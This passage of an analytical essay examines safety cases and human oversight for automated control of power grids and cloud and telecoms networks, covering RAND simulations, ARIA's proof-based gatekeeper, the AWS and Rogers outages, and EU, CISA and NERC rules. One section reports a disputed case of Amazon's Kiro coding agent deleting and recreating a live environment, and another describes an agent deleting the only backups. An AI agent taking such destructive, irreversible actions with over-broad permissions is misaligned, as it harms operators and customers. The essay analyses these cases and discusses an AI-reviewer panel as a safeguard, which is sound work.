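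Envelopes also don't restrict what homes do within them. If 100,000 batteries respond to the same price spike by switching from charging at 5 kW to exporting at 5 kW, the grid has to absorb a swing of 1,000 MW, even if every home stays within its limit. So envelopes solve the composition problem for a street's own equipment, but not for quantities the whole grid shares, such as frequency.

### Controllers that learn to share

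Another approach, multi-agent reinforcement learning, trains the controllers together by trial and error in a shared simulation, so that each learns to leave grid capacity for the others. It appeals to engineers because millions of cars, heat pumps and batteries would be hard to schedule from a central computer. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

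The usual training method penalizes controllers for breaking a limit and raises the penalty for as long as violations continue. This makes violations less frequent but not impossible. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), controllers trained this way to charge electric cars had voltage violations about 45% smaller than those of rival learned methods, and lower energy costs. Another safeguard would still have to stop the violations that remain.

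Some methods limit only an average. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trains controllers for a district of buildings with solar panels and batteries, and keeps the district's average total consumption below a threshold. A district that draws 12 MW for half the day and 6 MW for the other half averages 9 MW, so it meets an average limit of 10 MW but overloads a 10 MW line for twelve hours. Training controllers this way can reduce how often a checker has to intervene, but it doesn't replace the checker.

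### RAND's simulations of a grid with more and more AI

It might seem that the composition problem would ease if every operator became more capable. RAND, an American research organisation, tested a version of this idea. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model in which generators choose how much power to produce and aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, choose how much to take. Each operator's payoff has the form

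own profit − λ × |power consumed and lost − power generated|,

where λ is a large number, so everyone suffers when supply and demand do not match.

In each round, random failures cut some operators off from the communication network. One randomly chosen operator gets a turn, which it loses if it is cut off. It picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Tu), where u is the action's payoff to that operator and T sets how strongly it favours the best action. It therefore usually picks a good action but occasionally a poor one.

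In the model, an operator with AI can evaluate every possible action, while one without it considers only actions close to its current one. Tapia and colleagues tried one, three, six, ten and twelve AI operators of each type, as well as six of one type only. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

With few AI operators, overall welfare climbed steadily towards the best achievable level. With more of them it climbed faster, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a much worse outcome, and those that reached it did not recover. Welfare is negative in the model's units, and this outcome was about 300 times further from zero than the average result with one AI operator of each type.

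Suppose an operator that can choose any output level makes a rare mistake and cuts its output from 50 MW to zero. If the other operators can each change their output by only 5 MW per turn, they need ten correct turns to make up the loss, and some of them may make mistakes in the meantime. If the first operator had also been limited to 5 MW, one correct turn would have made up the loss.

RAND's popular account describes a system that performs well until "a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold", a phrase from the paper. The paper gives no exact number for this critical mass, and it is inconsistent about whether the most stable of the faster cases had three or six AI operators of each type. The account also describes thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", but RAND researchers simulated a simplified economic game in which lines could not overload and failures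 could not spread.

The working paper also had no formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the original model. When they tried, with a full menu for every operator and no mention of AI, many runs ended in the same bad outcome. This suggests that large moves combined with occasional mistakes cause the collapse, and that "AI" is mainly a label for the operators that can make large moves. The paper tested three other advantages (more frequent turns, fewer disconnections and a stronger preference for the best action), and none of them caused the collapse.

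Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or limiting AI to non-critical positions. Their simulations include no human overseers, so they offer little evidence for oversight. The simulations more directly support limiting how far any one operator can move in one step. When the researchers restricted the AI operators to nearby actions, the system settled at a stable level, but about 65 times further from zero than in the best cases where operators could choose from the full range of actions. Limiting step size, like dividing a line's available capacity in advance, makes the system more predictable but reduces performance somewhat.

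### Weaknesses that no single component has

Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety*, approach the same problem through the study of organisations. Their example is the microgrid, a small grid that can disconnect from the main one and run alone. They look for structural vulnerabilities, weaknesses in how the parts fit together that exist even without a storm or an attack.

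Gazos and colleagues start from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that accidents are most likely where parts interact in unexpected ways and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. He considered power grids a prime example of the second condition. Gazos and colleagues think AI could ease that condition, because a controller that adapts to changing conditions leaves more slack than a fixed sequence of switching. But they expect AI to worsen the first, because nobody specifies in advance how a learned controller turns its inputs into actions.

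One proposal is to judge a design by five properties: how complex its overall behaviour is, how tightly its parts are coupled, whether control is central or spread out, how much the system changes, and how well its controllers can adapt. Adaptability matters because human operators improvise when something new happens, but a learned controller is limited by its training data.

Suppose a microgrid has one learned controller for its battery and another for its heat pumps. The battery controller was trained when the heat pumps ran mostly at night. An engineer then retrains the heat-pump controller, and the new version moves much of the heating to the afternoon to use solar power. It passes all its own tests. But the battery controller was trained on a pattern of demand that has now changed, so the battery may be empty when the microgrid has to disconnect from the main grid. A safety case for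 either controller should therefore name the other and list the changes to it that require a new review.

This is a desk study of published designs, because most uses of AI in microgrids were still at the research stage. An assessor can use it to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often such weaknesses lead to a power cut.

### A proof before the controller may act

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to obtain much stronger evidence. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system control something important only with a proof that it will behave acceptably. Balancing an electricity grid was one of the suggested uses. The proposal has three parts:

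- A world model describes mathematically how the grid behaves, including what is uncertain about it.
- A safety specification states what must not happen, or how small its probability must be.
- A proof certificate shows that the controller, acting in the world model, meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

AI systems would help to write the model and find the proof, but teams of people would audit the model, because everything else relies on it. A certificate covers everything the controller might do from a range of starting conditions, whereas TwinGridShield predicts the result of one action from one estimated state.

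A toy example shows how a certificate can put a number on risk. Let m be the unused room on a line, in megawatts. Suppose that each minute m rises by 1 with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3, because the controllers tend to bring the flow back down. The certificate is the function

V(m) = (1/2)^m.

The checker has to confirm two things. When no room is left, V is 1. And V does not rise on average from one minute to the next, since

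(2/3)(1/2)^(m+1) + (1/3)(1/2)^(m−1) = (1/2)^m.

A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its starting value. A line that starts with 10 MW of room therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever running out. (The toy lets the room grow without limit, which a real line can't do, so a practical certificate would usually cover a fixed period.)

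V takes some ingenuity to find but only one line of algebra to check. This difference is central to ARIA's plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that it may be infeasible to prove by conventional means that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She suggests training a second network to serve as the certificate, so that AI does the difficult search and a simple checker verifies the result.

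### What happened to the grid projects

SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, was one of the programme's grid projects. It aimed to build a series of test problems and a software platform for multi-agent reinforcement learning, then extend the platform to the gatekeeper method. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs. One is GradMAP, a training method that coordinates large numbers of household devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of processors in an AI data centre so that the centre can help steady the grid's frequency.

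Both could be useful, but the project's summary does not mention a proof certificate for either. So far, SAGEflex seems to have made more visible progress on coordinating devices than on the guarantees grid operators lacked.

ARIA has changed direction twice. In November 2025 it stopped the second phase of its machine-learning work, which would have given one team £18 million to develop the specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency put the money into its modelling and proof tools instead.

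The second phase of applications, meant for physical systems such as grids, stayed in the plan until 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* then announced that this call would not go ahead and that the programme would concentrate on cybersecurity. It again gives the speed of AI progress as the reason, and says guaranteed tools are needed most urgently in cybersecurity. Existing projects will continue to their planned end, and a few may receive extensions.

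ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible use and does not say that the method failed on grids. But the change removed the most obvious route from these early projects to a demonstration on physical infrastructure, so the proposal remains largely untested on the kind of system this argument is about.

### What a proof settles

Proofs can settle much of the composition problem. Suppose each of the two controllers at the start of this section is proven never to add more than 5 MW, whatever the other does. Then together they cannot use more than the line's 10 MW of room, no matter which actions they take or in what order. Tests could not show this for a large system, because twenty controllers that can each be in ten conditions have 10²⁰ combinations, and a bad one could go untested.

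Proofs of this kind also make changes easier to manage. If an engineer replaces one controller, only that controller needs a new proof, as long as it provides the same guarantee to the others. In the microgrid example, the heat-pump controller might guarantee a maximum demand for each hour of the day. Moving the heating to the afternoon would then visibly break that guarantee before the battery ran empty.

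The proofs assume that the line has 10 MW of room. That figure comes from a rating and a measurement, either of which can be wrong. As Rafy's tests showed, a checker with overstated line ratings approves many unsafe actions, and a proof that used the same ratings would be wrong for the same reason. Ammann accepts this, and says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

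Assumptions about other parties are the hardest to audit. In the toy example, suppose another company connects a controller that makes the room fall with probability 0.45 instead of 1/3. The chance that a line with 10 MW of room eventually runs out rises from about 0.1% to (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or 13%. The old certificate still passes its check because its proof is correct, but the proof assumes the old probability. The modeller also can't assume that others obey the rules, since some Spanish plants in the 2025 cascade tripped at voltages they were required to withstand.

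Ammann proposes monitoring whether new observations still fit the model. Such monitoring would probably detect the new controller in the toy example after some hours of data. It would help much less with equipment that behaves normally until a rare fault occurs and then trips.

A modeller can avoid relying on other parties by assuming their worst-case behaviour. If neighbours outside the agreement could add as much as 8 MW to the line without warning, the controllers can safely share only the remaining 2 MW. A contract limiting the neighbours to 3 MW would free another 5 MW, but the proof would then depend on the neighbours honouring the contract.

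To check such a contract, each company would need evidence about equipment it does not own. Its neighbours may be unwilling to share their network data, and an outsider would find it hard to trust a proof about a confidential model. Cryptographic methods can show that a proof is valid without revealing what it is about. Ammann says these methods need further work before they suit proofs of this size, and the outsider would still have to establish that the hidden model describes the real network.

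## Automated changes in cloud and telecoms networks

Cloud and telecoms companies own most of the equipment whose settings they change, so they can try a change on a small part of the network, watch what happens and undo it if something goes wrong. A grid operator can rarely gather evidence this way. Such trials are tolerable because a bad setting usually interrupts a service without destroying equipment, though it can still cut millions of people off from payments and emergency calls.

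### How a network changes itself

Suppose a company wants to update 10,000 servers. In a staged rollout, software plans the change and applies it to 100 servers, then to 1,000, then to the rest. After each stage, health checks test whether the updated servers still respond correctly. If too many fail, the software restores the previous version (a rollback). Rate limits cap how much the automation can change in a given time.

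If the new version crashes each server with probability 1 in 50 per hour, an hour on 100 servers produces at least one crash with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

so the first stage will probably reveal the fault. At 1 in 1,000, the probability is only about 10%. But after the full rollout, that fault would crash about ten servers an hour out of 10,000, and the others can easily cover for them. The faults that escape the first stage tend to be the ones that do little damage.

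This reasoning fails when the servers share something that can overload. Suppose each updated region sends an extra 50,000 routes to a central router with room for 120,000 more. The first two regions pass every health check after their updates, but updating the third crashes the router for every region, including those that have not been updated.

### Levels of network autonomy

TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, grades networks by how much of the work software does:

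| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything, with tools to help them |
| 1 | Software carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Software runs some equipment by itself under set conditions |
| 3 | Software detects changes and adjusts one part of the network, sharing decisions with people |
| 4 | Software predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts, towards goals that people help to set |
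| 5 | Software does all of this for every service |

China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. By 2026 some operators were claiming level 4, usually for particular tasks such as locating faults or saving energy at mobile masts. These claims rest largely on self-assessment. The levels also measure how much people have handed over to the network, so a network can reach level 4 even if the argument for its safety is poor.

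### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

Many Amazon Web Services (AWS) products depend on its database service, DynamoDB. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the automation that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records left the record for its main address in Northern Virginia empty.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a DNS Planner and a DNS Enactor. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests across servers, and regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers to use and each one's share of the traffic. The Enactor puts the plan into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can continue if one fails.

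Before it starts on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts to apply it, but unusual delays force it to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner writes many more plans. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reaches the database's main address and writes plan 100 over plan 140. Its check was correct when it ran but is now out of date.
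4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deletes plans much older than 140. These include plan 100, which is now in force.

The main address then pointed to nothing. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair the records by hand.

A standard remedy for this kind of fault is to check and write in a single step, so that Enactor A can write plan 100 only if plan 99 is still in force at that moment. A separate checker could also block any automated change, whether an update or a deletion, that would leave an important address empty. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said that, before turning them back on, it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

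### Why three Enactors were not independent

Three Enactors in separate places protect well against a power failure or a broken machine. But all three ran the same program, took plans from the same Planner and changed the same records, so they also shared the fault.

Redundancy made this failure possible, because a single Enactor working through one plan at a time could not have overwritten a newer plan with an older one. The safety argument for redundant components must therefore address how they affect one another, as well as claim that they won't all stop at once.

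The regions were also not fully separate. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, relied on a service in Northern Virginia to look up user groups, so for about an hour and a half some customers in every region could not run queries with their usual credentials.

### Twelve more hours

Engineers found the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 am. The disruption lasted until 2:20 pm because fixing the original fault did not undo its effects.

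The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal required DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. Servers already running customers' programs kept running them, but AWS could not start new programs on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before it could finish them, and the retries made the queue longer.

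Suppose the system can handle 1,000 attempts a minute and an attempt expires after ten minutes. If 100,000 arrive at once, only the first 10,000 succeed. After that, the system works on attempts that have already expired while new ones join the back of the queue. If engineers admit only 5,000 at a time, none waits longer than five minutes, and all 100,000 finish in 100 minutes. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some machines, which cleared the queues.

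Health checks then caused a further problem. New servers entered service before their network settings had reached them, so they failed the checks although the equipment was healthy. Load balancer capacity was automatically removed when checks failed, restored when the next check passed, and then removed again. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy capacity back.

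AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose ten nodes can each carry 100 units of traffic and together carry 600. If faulty checks remove five, the other five have to carry 120 units each and are overloaded. With a limit of two removals, the remaining eight carry 75 each. If five nodes really have failed, however, the limit keeps three of them in service, and connections to them fail.

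### Rogers and the sixth phase

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, lost mobile, internet and other services for about a day. Many could not call emergency services. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), commissioned by Canada's telecoms regulator, found that earlier successes had reduced scrutiny of the change that caused the outage.

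Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. It initially rated the risk as "High", but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating as phases were completed without trouble. By the sixth phase the rating was "Low", so the change needed no laboratory test, extra scrutiny or approval from more senior staff.

In that phase, staff cleaning up the distribution routers' settings deleted a filter. The filter had kept those routers from passing a huge number of internet routes to the core routers, which direct traffic across the whole network. The core began to fail within two minutes, taking down both the mobile and fixed networks, which depended on it.

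The algorithm made an operating-record argument from very little evidence. Even if the phases had been identical and independent, five successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

Each phase of Rogers's upgrade was also a different change. A staged rollout repeats one change in more places, so each success is some evidence that the next will work. The success of Rogers's fifth phase was hardly evidence that deleting a filter in the sixth would be safe.

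A run of successes also cannot reduce the damage a failure would do. Suppose an operator has made the same small change on 299 similar routers without a failure, and can therefore put the failure probability below 1%. If the next router serves 5,000 people, the expected number who lose service is at most 50, and lighter approval seems reasonable. If the next change could disconnect 12 million people, that limit rises to 120,000. The consequences should therefore set a minimum level of scrutiny, regardless of past successes. Xona Partners similarly conclude that industry practice calls for close scrutiny and laboratory testing of a change like the second one.

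More scrutiny might still have missed the error, because a laboratory test would have revealed it only if the test network carried roughly as many routes as the real one. A limit on the number of routes a core router accepts would have been more dependable, since it works whatever risk rating a change receives. The core routers had no such limit, and Xona Partners say one could have prevented the failure. Rogers has since added this limit, a new risk algorithm and more laboratory testing.

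### The disputed role of an AI agent

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two recent AWS outages. According to its sources, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The sources said that such tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that no second person approved the changes in either incident, although AWS would normally require this. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

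Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. According to Amazon, any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default. Amazon also told the newspaper it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

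Amazon also said the claim that the second incident had affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

The dispute over the December outage is mostly about what to call the cause. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny it, and in both accounts the permissions were too broad. Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. A second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so this change is consistent with Amazon's explanation of simple user error, although The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile.

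In a safety case for bounded autonomy, the permissions are part of the pre-approved limits. An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also inherits any that the engineer should not have had. An engineer might never have used a permission to delete a whole environment, but an agent may use it as just another way to finish the task. So even by Amazon's account, the limits failed. This is weak evidence of how often such agents make mistakes, and neither side has published figures on that.

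A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was removed before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

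### A panel of AI reviewers

Permission checks don't assess whether an authorised deletion is sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups marked "active", misunderstands the label and deletes the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

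In one proposed design, an AI agent submits each change as a contract that lists the resources affected, the exact operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. The agent attaches the evidence it used. A panel of two, four or seven other AI models, each with a role such as database administrator or security auditor, reviews the proposal and votes, and some roles have a veto. The reviewers can read data but cannot change anything. A separate gate carries out the change only after it has verified the votes.

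The size of the panel and the votes needed depend on a risk score,

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), with R₀ = max(BP, γI, λD).

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege needed, I how irreversible the change is, D how sensitive the data are, and U how much relevant information is missing. All five run from 0 to 1, and γ, λ and η are settings. With γ = 0.9, η = 0.4 and U = 0.5, an irreversible deletion scores at least 0.92, while restarting a few servers (B = 0.1, P = 0.5, I = D = 0) scores 0.24.

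Unlike Rogers's score, this one does not fall after a run of successes. It would have rated deleting the filter as dangerous if whoever set B had recognised, as Rogers did not, that a change to the distribution routers could bring down the core.

Each vote also applies to only one version of the system's state. If the state has changed by the time the gate acts, the gate rejects the approval. This guards against the kind of stale check that let the AWS Enactor overwrite a newer plan.

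He and Yu tested a prototype on invented changes to cloud systems. The main results come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios, each run five times:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one AI model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

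The full panel approved about two of the 600 unsafe proposals, and its median review took 1.5 to 4.1 seconds. A panel of the same size built from a single model did no better than an agent reviewing its own work, because its members tended to make the same mistakes. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated failures among the different reviewers, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 8.4%.

This is early evidence. He and Yu wrote the scenarios and labels themselves, and the prototype belongs to their own platform. They did not test human reviewers, but assumed that a human review would typically take 12 minutes. The prototype's reviewers rely on evidence collected by the agent and the platform's picture of the system, so they could share a factual error, as the grid agent and its checker did. He and Yu acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety and that operators would have to keep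 measuring its failure rate as the models change.

### When rollback can replace a fallback state

Rollback works well for a faulty program on 100 servers because the old version is still available, the servers can run it, and everyone knows which change to undo. In a safety case, each of these conditions is a claim that needs evidence.

At Rogers, engineers lost remote access to the routers they had to fix, because the company's management network ran over the core that had failed and its control centre had no backup connection through another provider. Staff had to travel to the routers. Their phones used the same network, so Rogers sent them SIM cards from competitors. Rogers had made several changes during the same maintenance window. Engineers concentrated at first on undoing one of them and on the core routers, although the fault was in the distribution routers. They took about 14 hours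 to find the cause.

Some routers can reverse a change without outside help. The engineer enters the new settings and has a set time, such as ten minutes, to confirm them. If the change cuts the engineer off, the router receives no confirmation and restores the old settings. This is much closer to how a train's brakes work, because losing contact triggers the safe action. Rogers had not configured this feature on its core or distribution routers, but Xona Partners think it is unclear whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. An engineer who can still reach the router might confirm the change before the damage appears elsewhere.

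Rollback cannot work if a change has destroyed the earlier version, for example when an agent deletes the only backup. Even a reversible change may have effects that outlast it, as the expired leases at AWS did.

An earlier setting may also be wrong by the time someone restores it. When the delayed AWS Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one, it in effect performed an unintended rollback. An old plan may send traffic to load balancers that have since failed or been taken out of service. The engineers therefore have to show that the earlier setting is safe under present conditions, even if it worked before.

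Sometimes a better fallback is to stop making changes. The AWS servers that were already running customers' programs stayed healthy throughout the outage because they did not need a new lease to keep running. AWS also switched off the DNS automation worldwide, which prevented the same fault from occurring in another region. But a frozen network slowly becomes outdated as equipment fails and demand shifts, so the operator has to know how long it can stay frozen and have enough people to make urgent changes by hand.

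## What current rules require of human oversight

None of the main rules on AI in infrastructure requires a person to approve every action. European law requires that people be able to oversee a system and stop it. American grid standards barely address AI control, and functional-safety standards mainly require that a safety function still work when the controller is wrong. The guidance that comes closest to requiring approval of each action is voluntary.

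### The EU AI Act: people must be able to intervene

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure (which covers cloud services and public telecoms networks), road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. Trains and aircraft mostly come under their own sector laws.

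If a learned model controlled the feeder described in the first section, and a bad order could push homes' voltage out of the permitted band, the model would plausibly count as a safety component. But if a separate checker blocked every such order, the company could argue that the model's failure no longer endangered anyone. The checker might also fall outside the Act, which does not treat software that only follows human-written rules as AI. The company could therefore have fewer duties under the safer design. That is partly reasonable, but it relies heavily on the company's own claim that the checker works.

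Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

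This is supervision, which is less demanding than approving each action. Sharma and Pursiainen also conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. They note that the oversight measures can include built-in constraints the system cannot override, which are similar to pre-approved limits.

The duty to provide a safe stop is hard to meet on a grid. If an operator stops one of RTE's zonal controllers, nothing happens at first, but the zone may no longer be able to withstand the next fault. The stop is safe only if operators can then reduce the power flows quickly enough, so the developer needs evidence that they can, as well as evidence that the stop button works.

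The Act does require approval of individual decisions in one area, remote biometric identification. If a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. The legislators could have written a similar rule for infrastructure but did not. There is usually time for two people to spend a few minutes checking a match, but an overloaded power line often needs a faster response.

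The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. Those for critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. As a result, nobody has yet tested in practice what Article 14 requires of a grid controller.

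### Joint guidance on operational technology

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. It does not forbid such control, and the agencies state that it imposes no requirements.

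The agencies distinguish passive AI systems, which only make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through the process they already use to approve changes. The agencies urge caution with active systems, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest adding points at which a person has to step in, triggered for instance by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor.

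On the feeder, the controller might act alone while every predicted voltage stayed between 0.97 and 1.03 times the nominal value, but need an operator's approval outside that range. The operator would not have to approve hundreds of routine changes, but would still get the hardest cases, perhaps with the least time to think. The threshold therefore has to be far enough from the real limit to give the operator enough time to decide.

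The guidance is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. A language-model agent whose actions must pass a physics check seems compatible with this advice, but only for the quantities the check covers, because for those the check determines what is safe. TwinGridShield did not test voltage, so an agent checked by it would in effect make the safety decisions about voltage.

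For fail-safe design, CISA and its partners recommend that operators:

- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
- set performance thresholds at which they will do so;
- write into their emergency procedures how to bypass or replace the AI system.

Manual control is a fallback only if staff still know how to do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose this skill, and recommend training them to check the AI's output by other means, such as separate voltage readings or their own senses.

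The guidance is less useful to a company that has already decided to let a controller act. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, in which AI reads data and recommends repairs. It also recommends designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a standing connection back in. A controller has to send orders, so it must either have such a connection or run inside the network. The guidance does not supply the further arguments a company would need in either case.

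### NERC and American grid standards

NERC, which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, published a paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but it created no duties. Later material from the organisations around NERC is consistent with keeping AI in an advisory role. Texas RE is the regional body that oversees compliance with the standards in Texas. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE in March 2026, calls AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators. It describes a process in which an operator reviews a model's prediction before anyone makes a decision, and it recommends fitting AI into the existing standards.

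NERC's reliability standards do not appear to contain any rule written for AI control. They require grid operators to staff certain control-room positions with certified people, but they do not require those people to approve each automatic action. PRC-012-2 has long allowed remedial action schemes to act without human approval after a review. A company that wants to automate more is therefore subject to general duties written for other equipment.

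According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards set strict rules on access, vulnerability checks and changes for any system with access to the grid's critical computers, and these rules are difficult to satisfy if the system's developer updates the model often. Freezing the model between reviews would make it easier to comply and to keep the safety case current.

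NERC is now reviewing the CIP standards. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the new risks against which NERC will evaluate them. A NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association said the operating environment was changing faster than the standards. Because these are security standards, even a thorough revision might specify who can access a controller but not which actions the controller may take without human approval.

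A voluntary project, EPRI's SAFERai.power, comes closer to addressing that question. The project, whose founding members include NERC, plans a risk framework that covers levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. It also plans "evidence packages", templates in which suppliers and utilities document a system's risks. That sounds like part of a safety case, although a template cannot show whether the evidence in it is sound.

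Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had addressed AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened a formal examination, which asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, none of which is real-time control.

### How functional-safety standards treat learned components

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly, such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when pressure rises. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, requires identifying which functions keep the risk tolerable and specifying how reliable they have to be. It does not require checking whether a person approved an action.

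The 2010 edition hardly mentions AI. It recommends against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above, and offers no established way to show that a learned model meets an integrity level. Engineers therefore usually keep the learned model out of the safety function and put a conventional checker or shutdown system around it.

The controller's quality still matters under this arrangement. Under IEC 61508, engineers cannot claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for a control system not developed as a safety system. Suppose a controller performs at that level and the checker wrongly passes one dangerous order in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous order gets through about once in 11,400 years. If the controller is instead a language-model agent that proposes a dangerous order every day, one gets through the same checker about every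 2.7 years.

*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), a technical report from 2024, goes further but sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI partly by the AI's role. The AI may perform a safety function itself, help engineers develop one, or work outside the safety function, with or without the ability to affect it indirectly. The feeder's controller is outside the safety function, but it could still affect the checker, for example by sending so many requests that the checker responds too late.

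The other question is how well engineers can assure the technology, for which the report has three classes:

| Class | What engineers can do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Apply the existing functional-safety standards | A short decision tree that people can read in full |
| II | Add further methods that together show the required properties | A small neural network with a narrow, well-tested task |
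| III | No known set of methods is sufficient | A large language model that decides when to disconnect a line |

(The examples are illustrative, and an assessor might well dispute the second one.)

A second document from 2024, ISO/IEC TS 8200, deals with controllability. As Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, it focuses on whether people can observe the system, whether control can pass between machine and person, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers verify all this. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if a person can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. An RTE zonal controller may have 15 seconds to send an order, so nobody could take over within a single event, and "in time" can only mean before the next one.

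### The case for keeping an approver

The best argument for a human approver is that a person answers for what they approve. An operator can lose a licence or a job, and can explain a decision to an inquiry. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to machines makes it less clear whether designers, operators or owners are responsible. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found experimentally that participants relied less blindly on an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

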